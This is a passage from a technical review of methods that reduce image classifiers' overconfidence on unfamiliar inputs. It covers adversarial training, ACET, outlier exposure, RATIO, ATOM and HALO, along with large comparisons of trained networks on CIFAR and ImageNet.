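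Proposed remedies have improved classification in some experiments but not all. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón add a loss term that pulls labelled images towards fixed, perpendicular vectors, one per class. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 74.8% with the supervised contrastive loss to 82.1%. Jeong and colleagues represent each image by a probability distribution instead of a point and penalise distributions that stray from an even spread over the sphere. On CIFAR-100, this nearly doubled the number of dominant directions in the features and raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.6% to 54.6%. But adding the same penalty to the supervised contrastive loss lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 57.6% to 48.3%.

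## Experiments with adversarial training on images

Contrastive losses leave the last layer free to be as confident as before, whereas adversarial training acts directly on the class probabilities. Researchers developed it as a defence against attackers, who can make a network misclassify a photo by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Its effect on unfamiliar inputs depends on which inputs the search for the worst change starts from and what output the network is trained to give for the changed inputs.

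### The ordinary objective

Let $f_w(x)$ be the class probabilities that a network with weights $w$ gives to an input $x$, and let $L$ be the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, write ordinary adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\bigl(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

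The norm $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent. This method moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ back to that limit, and repeats. Training then updates the weights with one step that lowers the loss on the resulting image. A common variant leaves half the images in each batch unchanged, which usually improves accuracy on clean images and weakens the defence.

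A one-dimensional example shows how this affects confidence. Each input is a number $x$, positive for one class and negative for the other, and the classifier assigns the positive class probability $\sigma(wx)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The margin of a point is its distance from the boundary at zero. Suppose 90% of the points have margin 1 and 10% have margin 0.1. A point with margin $m$ has loss $\log(1+e^{-wm})$, which falls as $w$ rises. Ordinary training therefore drives $w$ to infinity, and the confidence tends to 1 even for points very close to the boundary.

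Now let the search move each point by up to 0.3. The margins shrink to 0.7 and −0.2, and the loss becomes

$$0.9 \log\bigl(1+e^{-0.7w}\bigr) + 0.1 \log\bigl(1+e^{0.2w}\bigr)$$

The second term grows with $w$, because the points near the boundary now lie on the wrong side of it. The minimum is at $w \approx 5.3$, where the confidence is 0.63 at margin 0.1 and 0.995 at margin 1. At a distance of 10 from the boundary, the confidence is about $1 - 10^{-23}$.

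The loss keeps the weight $w$ finite only because some points are close enough to the boundary for an adversarial perturbation to push them across it. If all points had margin 1, $w$ would grow without bound under adversarial training too. The loss also has no term for an input at distance 10, where there are no training points.

### Ordinary adversarial training and OOD images

Real networks behave much as the example suggests. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six OOD sets: house numbers, CIFAR-100, classrooms, ImageNet photographs and two kinds of noise. They limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. Before comparing confidences, they used temperature scaling to calibrate each network on familiar images.

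Mean confidence on the OOD sets was 62.0% after ordinary training and 55.2% after adversarial training with changes of length up to 0.25. But detection got worse, and the average AUROC of the softmax score fell from 0.942 to 0.927. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 96.2% to 94.0%, and a well-calibrated network that makes more mistakes is less confident on familiar images, which brings its confidence on them closer to its confidence on OOD images. With changes of up to 0.5, the AUROC was 0.889 and the accuracy 90.8%. For networks trained on house numbers, this stronger training even raised mean confidence on OOD images, from 61.5% to 67.1%.

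### Low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues wanted low confidence away from the training data, so they started from noise. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\bigl(f_w(x_i), y_i\bigr) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_k \log p_k(z)\Bigr]$$

Here $z$ is a noise image, and the second term is the logarithm of the network's confidence on it. This term is lowest when each of the $K$ classes gets probability $1/K$. With $\lambda = 1$, half of each batch consists of noise. The researchers made the noise by either shuffling the pixels of a training image or drawing pixel values at random. They then blurred the result, which gives it some of the smoothness of photographs, and stretched the contrast back to the full range.

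Noise images are so varied that a network may never see enough of them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore replaces each noise image by the worst image near it:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

The search starts at $z$ and changes the pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence in its top class. Training then lowers the confidence at the point $u$ where the search ends. Hein and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.3$, almost a third of the pixel range, and used 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to cover that distance. Changes this large could destroy the object in a photo, but noise contains no object, and the images the search found looked nothing like the training classes. For the test, they ran a stronger search of 200 steps and called the result adversarial noise.

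These are the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with softmax confidence as the detection score:

| Test images | Mean confidence, ordinary | CEDA | ACET | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% | – | – |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 0.850 | 0.981 |
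| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 0.872 | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 0.856 | 0.852 |

CEDA made the network unsure about noise, but a short search near the noise images still found images that it classified with near certainty. ACET, which trains on the images found by a worst-case search, fixed this. For house numbers, most of the improvement came from training on plain noise. On CIFAR-100, the closest of these sets to the training data, neither method made a difference. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with ACET.

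A network can satisfy the noise term by learning to recognise noise, which needn't affect how it treats photographs. How much ACET lowers confidence on other unfamiliar images seems to depend on the familiar data. In networks that classify house numbers, it lowered mean confidence on classrooms from 72.2% to 14.8% and on CIFAR-10 photos from 73.2% to 43.5%. In networks that classify handwritten digits, it lowered mean confidence on pictures of clothing from 65.4% to 23.9%, but confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 82.1% to 75.2%.

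ACET also lowered confidence on adversarially altered photos, even though the network had never trained on them. When an attacker altered CIFAR-10 test photos to cause mistakes, mean confidence was 100% for the ordinary network and 63.3% for the ACET network.

The result for house numbers may not be reliable. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, retrained the same methods and found that ACET lowered mean confidence on house numbers only from 84.2% to 82.2%, while CEDA lowered it to 71.6%. Their ACET network had the lowest possible confidence on adversarial noise, as in 2019. It's unclear why the house-number results differed so much. The two groups' networks had different test errors (6.9% for ACET in the newer work), so their set-ups were not identical. On ImageNet, neither method changed mean confidence on any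 of five OOD photo collections by more than 1.2 percentage points.

### Scaling up noise after ACET

By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, ACET can at most delay a ReLU network's certainty about scaled-up inputs. To measure the delay, they ran their test with scaled-up noise on the ACET networks too. The table gives the median factor at which confidence reached 99.9%, and the share of images that still got more than 95% after clipping:

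| Familiar data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Clipped images above 95%, ordinary | Clipped images above 95%, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

For digits, the factor became so large that the theorem hardly matters in practice. For CIFAR-100, the factor did not change, but none of the clipped images kept a high confidence. ACET evidently changed that network's response to extreme images with valid pixel values, but values outside the valid range could still make it certain just as easily. For house numbers, half of the clipped images kept a high confidence.

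### Targets that fade with distance

Stutz and colleagues changed the output that the network is trained to produce near familiar images. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be fully certain of the correct class everywhere within $\epsilon$ of a photo. They argue that a network cannot sensibly extend this certainty further out, because the predicted class must change somewhere, but that it can extend uniform probabilities in any direction.

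Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, first searches for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest probability to any wrong class. It then trains the network towards a mixture of the correct label and the uniform distribution:

$$t = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1 - \min\Bigl(1, \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\Bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

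Here $e_y$ puts probability 1 on the correct class, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Stutz and colleagues used $\rho = 10$, which makes the target confidence fall very quickly with distance from the photo. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 1 at the photo itself, 0.41 at a tenth of the maximum distance and 0.101 at half of it. The other half of each batch is unchanged photos with their usual labels, to keep the network confident on those.

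A network with hidden layers can learn this, unlike the one-dimensional classifier above, whose output $\sigma(wx)$ can only become more certain with distance. When Stutz and colleagues gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, their network's probabilities were nearly uniform for most of the transition. A network with ordinary adversarial training stayed highly confident throughout, even on blends that looked like neither digit.

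The fading target also removes a conflict that lowers accuracy in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, exactly $\epsilon$ apart, with different labels, and one of them occurs 30% of the time. The search can move each onto the other, so the network is trained to be certain of two classes at the same point. Stutz and colleagues proved that its error is then at least 30%, which it achieves by misclassifying the rarer input. With fading targets the error can be zero, because the target for an input moved by the full $\epsilon$ does not favor any class.

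In their experiments, the classifier rejects an input if its confidence falls below a threshold that 99% of correctly classified familiar images pass. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where both adversarial methods trained on half unchanged photos and half photos with pixel changes of up to 0.03:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Ordinary adversarial training | Fading targets |
|---|---|---|---|
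| Test error, nothing rejected | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Test error after rejection | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial noise accepted | 83.3% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Error under the attack used in training | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Error under changes of Euclidean length up to 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Error on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photos | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.5% |

The network with fading targets rejected all adversarial noise, even though it was never trained on noise. It also lost much less accuracy than the network with ordinary adversarial training and was more robust to an attack of an unfamiliar shape. But an error of 52% is still high, and the main comparison includes no photographs of unknown objects. ACET also made networks unsure about adversarial noise, but it did not change their confidence on CIFAR-100 photos.

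### Real images as outliers

If noise teaches a network too little about photographs, one can use photographs as outliers. Outlier exposure adds to the usual loss the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's probabilities on an outlier $x'$:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

Outlier exposure's extra term, like CEDA's, is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. Augustin and colleagues drew their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of small images. For CIFAR-10 networks, outlier exposure reduced mean confidence on the six OOD sets from 62.0% to 31.9%. The AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.996 on classrooms but barely changed on CIFAR-100, going from 0.916 to 0.914. Meinke and Hein had found a large gain on CIFAR-100, from 0.873 to 0.953. Augustin and colleagues' ordinary network had a higher AUROC than Meinke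 and Hein's, which may explain part of the difference in gains, but not why their network trained with outlier exposure scored lower.

A search near the outliers still finds images with high confidence, as it did near noise with CEDA. RATIO, the method of Augustin and colleagues, runs a worst-case search around familiar images and another around outliers:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u-x \rVert_2 \leq \epsilon_i} L\bigl(f_w(u), y\bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u-x' \rVert_2 \leq \epsilon_o} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

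Without the search in the first term, this method would be ACET with photographs in place of noise. For CIFAR-10, the radius was 1 around outliers and 0.25 or 0.5 around familiar images. The table shows the results with 0.25. In the row for attacked OOD images, an attacker may change each image by a distance of up to 1 to raise the model's confidence.

| Measure | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | ACET | Ordinary adversarial | RATIO |
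|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 96.4% | 94.1% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| Mean confidence, OOD | 62.0% | 31.9% | 39.1% | 55.2% | 33.9% |
| AUROC, average | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.950 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.891 | 0.916 |
| AUROC, attacked OOD images | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.819 | 0.420 | 0.843 |

RATIO helps mainly when images have been adversarially perturbed. On unchanged out-of-distribution images, it did slightly worse than outlier exposure, which doesn't require a search for adversarial perturbations and doesn't reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RATIO and ordinary training performed equally well.

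RATIO did worse with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4%. The AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.732 on CIFAR-10 photos but rose from 0.732 to 0.996 on uniform noise. The average AUROC over all six sets rose from 0.840 to 0.869, which hides the drop on CIFAR-10 photos.

ACET was hard to train with photographs as outliers. In a 50-layer network, confidence on CIFAR-10 test photos repeatedly fell to about 10%, so the network was no longer confident on any input. The ACET results above come from an 18-layer network, and on CIFAR-100 training failed at both sizes. Adding the search around familiar images made training stable.

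Training a network to be less confident on outliers also makes it less confident on familiar images. Before temperature scaling, the RATIO network was underconfident on CIFAR-10, with a calibration error of 20%, but its error was only 6.6% on a mixture of half familiar images and half outliers with random labels. A network with ordinary adversarial training had an error of 1.1% on familiar images and 24.2% on the mixture. Which of the two is better calibrated therefore depends on how many unfamiliar inputs one expects. The table shows confidences after temperature scaling, which for RATIO meant dividing the logits by 0.43, making the network more confident on all inputs.

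### Choosing hard outliers

Most images in a huge random collection look nothing like the familiar classes, so a network soon learns to handle them and gains little from seeing more. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) selects the useful ones. Its network has an extra class for outliers, and the probability of that class serves as the detection score. At the start of each pass through the data, the current network scores 400,000 randomly drawn outliers. Training then uses 100,000 of those with the lowest scores, which look most like the familiar classes to the network.

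The method skips the top-ranked images (50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 200,000 for CIFAR-100) because the collection also contains pictures that belong to the familiar classes or nearly do. It runs a worst-case search on half of the selected outliers in each batch and leaves the other half unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the two ingredients. The table gives the FPR@95, averaged over six OOD sets. An attacked image has pixel changes that make the detector classify it as familiar.

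| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unchanged | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100.0% |
| Random outliers with search | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| Hard outliers without search | 1.9% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 100.0% |
| Hard outliers with search (ATOM) | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

On unchanged OOD images, choosing hard outliers helped much more than the adversarial search, which was essential only against attackers. All six OOD sets show house numbers, textures or scenes, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the methods work on near-OOD images.

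Chen and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for the selection using a simple model. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. Outliers just beyond the edge can be used to tell a well-placed ball from a badly placed one, but far-away outliers cannot. For one choice of the gap between familiar and OOD inputs, using the nearby outliers reduces the number of familiar examples needed from the order of $d^{3/4}$ to the order of $\sqrt{d}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a drop from 1,000 to 100 when $d$ is 10,000.

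They then tested changes that the network had not trained on. They made 75 versions of each OOD image, with blur, noise and other corruptions, and kept the one that the detector scored as most familiar. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data, the FPR@95 was 56% for outlier exposure and 25% for ATOM. ATOM hardly helped with CIFAR-100, where the figures were nearly 100% and 93%. When Chen and colleagues replaced the collection of tiny images with a shrunken version of ImageNet, the FPR@95 for CIFAR-100 on unchanged OOD images fell from 32% to 15%.

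### How far the training outliers carry

A later comparison gives particularly clear evidence that outlier exposure teaches networks what the training outliers look like. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with outliers from TIN597, a set of small ImageNet photographs. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.9997 on Tiny ImageNet, which has similarly shrunken photographs but shares no images with the training outliers. On CIFAR-100, which is also a near OOD set, its AUROC was only 0.906. So at least part of the near-perfect result must come from properties that Tiny ImageNet shares with the training outliers, rather than from a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

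*RODEO* (2025) likewise reports that the results of outlier exposure depend strongly on how close the outliers are to the familiar data. It recommends varied outliers that resemble the familiar images but clearly show something else.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested whether one worst-case search could replace two. They trained a small network on points in a plane, with one square region for each of two classes and two more for outliers. Searching only around the familiar points made their labels stable, but an attacker could still push outliers past the detector. Searching only around the outliers protected the detector but left the labels open to attack. The network resisted both attacks only when training included both searches. The result is less clear-cut for photographs, because the ACET network of Augustin and colleagues still classified 52% of attacked test photos correctly,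 compared with none for the ordinary network.

Their own method, HALO, treats the answer and its stability separately. For an outlier $x'$ with class probabilities $p(x')$, the loss is

$$\text{KL}\bigl(p(x'), U\bigr) + \beta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \text{KL}\bigl(p(x'),\, p(x'+\delta)\bigr)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $U$ is the uniform distribution and $\beta = 3$. The first term makes the network unsure about the outlier itself, and the second keeps its probabilities steady nearby. Familiar images get the same second term, the usual classification loss, and a further term that limits the loss of accuracy. On unchanged images, with CIFAR-10 as familiar data, the AUROCs were:

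| Training | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.906 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| TRADES (search around familiar images) | 0.717 | 0.801 | 0.737 |
| ALOE (search around both) | 0.738 | 0.798 | 0.766 |
| HALO | 0.834 | 0.946 | 0.961 |

HALO was much better than the two older adversarial methods, but all three detected unchanged OOD images less well than outlier exposure. In return, they offer limited resistance to attacks. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found no method with an AUROC above 0.5 when an attacker could change both familiar and OOD images.

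ALOE has the same objective as RATIO, which reached 0.916 on CIFAR-100. The networks and outliers differed, but the size of the allowed image changes is a likely reason for much of the gap. ALOE allowed each of an image's 3,072 pixel values to change by 8/255, for a total Euclidean length of up to 1.74. RATIO allowed 0.25 around familiar images. With a larger radius, a greater number of familiar images can be within reach of another class, like the points with margin 0.1 in the one-dimensional example, and training makes the network less certain about all of them.

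Adversarial training can also help a detector that uses more than the network's confidence. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that small changes to an image lower the detection scores of OOD inputs more easily than those of familiar ones. Its detector, PRO, scores images after making such changes, and worked much better on adversarially trained networks, whose scores for familiar images are steadier. Adversarial training could therefore be useful for detection even where it worsens the plain softmax score.

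### Outliers made from the training images

Tang and colleagues make outliers from the training images instead of collecting them or searching for a worst case. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, first turns each training image into a vector of 256 numbers. The method divides the space of these vectors into one cell per training image, so that each cell gets an equal share of random points. Of the pairs of neighbouring cells, it picks the 10% whose image vectors point in the most different directions. It blends the two vectors in each pair and turns the result back into a picture, which typically mixes features of several classes. These blends make up half of each training batch, and the classifier is trained to give them low-confidence predictions.

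With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, mean confidence on house numbers fell from 84.2% to 13.2%, far below the results of CEDA and ACET in the same experiments. Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 fell from 86.0% to 64.8%, the lowest value of the eight methods compared, including two that used outside photographs. Test error rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, mean confidence on CIFAR-10, the near OOD dataset, rose from 56.3% to 61.9% instead of falling, and test error rose from 23.0% to 27.7%.

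On ImageNet, the method lowered stated confidence without making OOD images much easier to detect:

| OOD photographs | Mean confidence, ordinary | Mean confidence, new method | FPR@95, ordinary | FPR@95, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 43.8% | 35.0% | 66.8% | 64.0% |
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 35.8% | 31.0% | 52.8% | 49.2% |
| SUN (scenes) | 46.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
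| Textures | 46.5% | 38.8% | 66.1% | 66.5% |

On textures, confidence fell by almost eight points, yet the FPR@95 rose slightly. On the unscaled probabilities, the network became less confident about unfamiliar photographs but more overconfident about familiar ones. Its mean confidence on the ImageNet test photos rose from 79.7% to 88.9%, while its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.6%. That 15-point gap implies a calibration error of at least 15%. Tang and colleagues report 2.7%, which is possible only if they measured it on different probabilities, for instance after temperature scaling.

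## Comparisons of many trained models

The experiments described so far trained a few networks in different ways and compared the results. Such an experiment can show that a change in training causes an effect, but the effect may depend on the network, the detection score or the details of training. For example, ACET greatly lowered confidence on images of house numbers in tests by Hein and colleagues, but hardly lowered it in tests by Tang and colleagues. Another approach is to collect dozens of networks that other people have already trained and look for patterns that hold across them.

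Ready-made networks usually differ in several ways, which makes it harder to identify what causes a difference in their confidence. An adversarially trained network may also have seen more data than the ordinary network it is compared with. Accuracy is a particular problem because adversarial training tends to lower it, and a network that makes more mistakes will often be less confident for that reason alone.

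### Seventy-one adversarially trained networks

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares each of 71 adversarially trained networks with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The adversarially trained networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences against small pixel changes. Of the 71, 49 classify images from CIFAR-10, 17 from CIFAR-100 and five from ImageNet.

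Their main measures are the average confidence $\hat z$ on wrong answers, which they call overconfidence, and the average shortfall from full confidence on right answers, or underconfidence:

$$o = \mathbb{E}[\hat z \mid \text{wrong}], \qquad u = \mathbb{E}[1 - \hat z \mid \text{right}]$$

This differs from calibration. A network that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its $o$ is 0.9. Both numbers can be zero only if the network has full confidence whenever it is right and zero confidence whenever it is wrong.

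The ordinary networks had high confidence in nearly all their predictions, whether correct or incorrect. The adversarially trained networks had lower confidence in both cases and were consistently less overconfident. This held on unchanged photos, on corrupted photos, and under two attacks, PGD and Squares. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is the attack that most adversarial training uses. Squares alters the image at random until the label changes. It uses only the network's outputs, and the networks had not trained on it.

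Four CIFAR-10 networks were much less confident than the rest. They form two pairs, each with one ordinarily trained network and one adversarially trained network. Both networks in the first pair scale features and class weights to a fixed length, much like the classifier with cosine logits, and both in the second average three networks. Within each pair, the ordinarily trained network's confidence was as unusually low as the adversarially trained one's, so the low confidence must come largely from the architecture.

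The pairs are not closely matched in other respects. One ordinary network with 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 seems to have been paired with five adversarially trained networks. Four of those five were more accurate than the ordinary network, with accuracies of up to 92.2%. Since adversarial training normally lowers accuracy, these four probably benefited from extra data or better tuning. Some pairs also share an ordinary network, so the 71 pairs are not 71 independent tests.

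### A calibration error of 0.67

Grabinski and colleagues also report the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Networks | Unchanged photos | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The 0.67 for ordinary networks on unchanged photos cannot be the usual ECE. Those networks' accuracies ranged from 76% to 96% and averaged 92%. Even if they had all assigned 100% confidence to every prediction, their average ECE would have been only 0.08.

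Underconfidence could in principle produce a larger error. Within each confidence bin, the gap between accuracy and average confidence is at most the average distance of the individual confidences from 1 (for right answers) or 0 (for wrong ones). This gives

$$\text{ECE} \leq P(\text{wrong})\, o + P(\text{right})\, u$$

A network with 95% accuracy could have an ECE of 0.67 only if $u$ were at least $(0.67 - 0.05)/0.95 \approx 0.65$. Its average confidence on right answers would then be 0.35 or less, but Grabinski and colleagues found that ordinary networks were highly confident in their right answers.

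The figures under attack are just as odd. The ordinary networks' ECE barely changes between unchanged photos and PGD, although their accuracy under attack is 0%. A possible explanation is that the definition in the paper has an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$\text{ECE}_p = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl|\hat z - P(\text{right} \mid \hat z)\bigr|^p\Bigr]^{1/p}$$

The usual error uses $p = 1$. As $p$ grows, the formula approaches the largest gap at any confidence level, and a few confident mistakes can make that gap very large.

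The table is therefore poor evidence that adversarial training improves calibration on familiar photos. If the 0.19 for adversarially trained networks is a standard ECE, it is higher than the 0.08 the ordinary networks would have had if they were always 100% confident. Grabinski and colleagues caution that adversarially trained networks are less confident when wrong but not always better calibrated on unchanged photos.

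### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Lower confidence on mistakes is of little use if confidence on right answers falls just as much. On unchanged CIFAR photos, both kinds of network were about equally good at separating right from wrong answers by confidence, with a slight advantage for ordinary networks on one measure. On ImageNet, the ordinary network did best. Grabinski and colleagues give AUROCs for some individual CIFAR-10 networks:

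| Network | Unchanged photos | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Small, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Larger, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Larger, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Under PGD, the ordinary networks do worse than chance because the attack makes them more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, a failure that adversarial training removes.

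The evidence on Squares is less consistent. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are no better than ordinary ones at detecting mistakes under this unseen attack, and suspect that these networks have overfitted to the attacks used in training. On one measure, the two groups' averages over all CIFAR-10 networks are almost equal, which supports this conclusion. But the adversarially trained networks are clearly better in the table above, and another passage of the paper also describes them as better. It is therefore unsettled whether the benefit carries over to a new attack. Both attacks also try only to change the label, not to manipulate the confidence.

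On corrupted photos, the adversarially trained networks were usually better at detecting their own mistakes, but they were worse when the corruption was fog or a change in brightness, contrast or saturation. None of these tests included objects from unknown classes.

### Easily attacked images

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared images that were easy or hard for a single network, rather than comparing networks. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, they trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the predicted class. They then ranked the images by the size of that change and divided them into ten equal groups.

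Both accuracy and confidence rose with the size of the change needed to alter the network's prediction, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest for the most easily attacked images and close to zero for the hardest to attack. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting. When they trained the same network five times, its predictions were also less stable on easily attacked images.

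An image that is easy to attack lies close to the boundary between two classes. A classifier should be unsure about it, but ordinary training still pushes its confidence towards 1, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

Qin and colleagues used this finding to improve calibration without adversarial training. They divided the training images into groups by how easily an ordinary network could be fooled on them, and gave each group $r$ its own target probability $t_r$ for the correct class. After each pass through the data, they adjusted the target using the corresponding group of held-out images:

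$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r)$$

Suppose a group has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.65. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its target falls by 0.02 and keeps falling until confidence matches accuracy. This form of label smoothing improved calibration more than other forms did, particularly on shifted data.

The link between attacks and calibration concerns inputs near a decision boundary. An input far from the training data can also be far from every decision boundary, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, so a network may give it high confidence that an attack can't easily change.

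### Fifty-six networks with one architecture

The largest comparison of training methods for OOD detection removes two of the confounders. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, used 56 networks that all have the same architecture, ResNet-50, and all trained on ImageNet. They include:

- 15 networks from a series on adversarial training, one of which had an attack size of zero and is therefore an ordinary network;
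- 22 with unusual image alterations;
- seven that first learned features with a contrastive or related method and then got a classification layer trained with labels;
- ten with modern recipes designed for high accuracy.

The other two are the original ResNet-50 and a network with frozen random filters. Nobody had trained any of the 56 for OOD detection.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight OOD sets. Two near OOD sets contain objects outside the ImageNet classes, and three far OOD sets contain wildlife, textures and varied objects. Two sets they call extreme contain handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the last set contains synthetic images.

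In this comparison, the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. The pattern appeared on all four kinds of OOD data.

The fall is much less certain than the rise. A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, and it is statistically significant only because each network contributes many combinations of detector and OOD data. Some detectors also declined sharply on the most accurate networks, while others hardly declined.

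### Where adversarial and contrastive networks stand

Most of the networks on the low-accuracy side are adversarially trained, so the rise largely reflects the strength of that training. The paper's supplement gives each network's averages over all detectors and OOD sets. In the table below, attack size is the permitted Euclidean length of the change, and calibration error is measured on familiar photos.

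| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (attack size 0) | 75.9% | 3.5% | 0.889 | 42% |
| Adversarial, size 0.5 | 73.2% | 1.6% | 0.875 | 48% |
| Adversarial, size 3 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 0.799 | 66% |
| Adversarial, size 5 | 56.2% | 12.7% | 0.745 | 71% |
| SimCLRv2 | 75.0% | 3.6% | 0.880 | 42% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 passes | 74.6% | 2.3% | 0.856 | 50% |
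| SwAV | 75.3% | 2.5% | 0.841 | 53% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 2.0% | 0.875 | 40% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 6.5% | 0.790 | 63% |

Mild adversarial training more than halved the calibration error but made detection slightly worse. Stronger training worsened both. The five networks whose training limited the change to each pixel showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of about 0.71 at the largest limit. Because these networks come from one series with increasing attack sizes, they are better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison as a whole. The decline in detection agrees with the results of Augustin and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

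None of the seven contrastive and related networks had a higher average AUROC than the ordinary network, although DINO and SimCLRv2 had a slightly lower FPR@95. (SwAV and DINO are closely related to contrastive training but do not directly push the features of different images apart.) Longer training raised MoCo v3's AUROC slightly, from 0.841 after 100 passes through the data to 0.853 after 300 and 0.856 after 1,000.

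The poor result of the supervised contrastive network is surprising, since Keshtmand and colleagues found that this loss usually improves the Mahalanobis score. But only four of the 21 detectors rely solely on features from the second-to-last layer. The average mostly reflects detectors that use logits or combine them with features, so it is weak evidence of how well a distance score would work on contrastive features. The result also comes from a single network. The comparison does show that contrastive training gives no general advantage to someone who picks a detector without regard to how the network learned its features.

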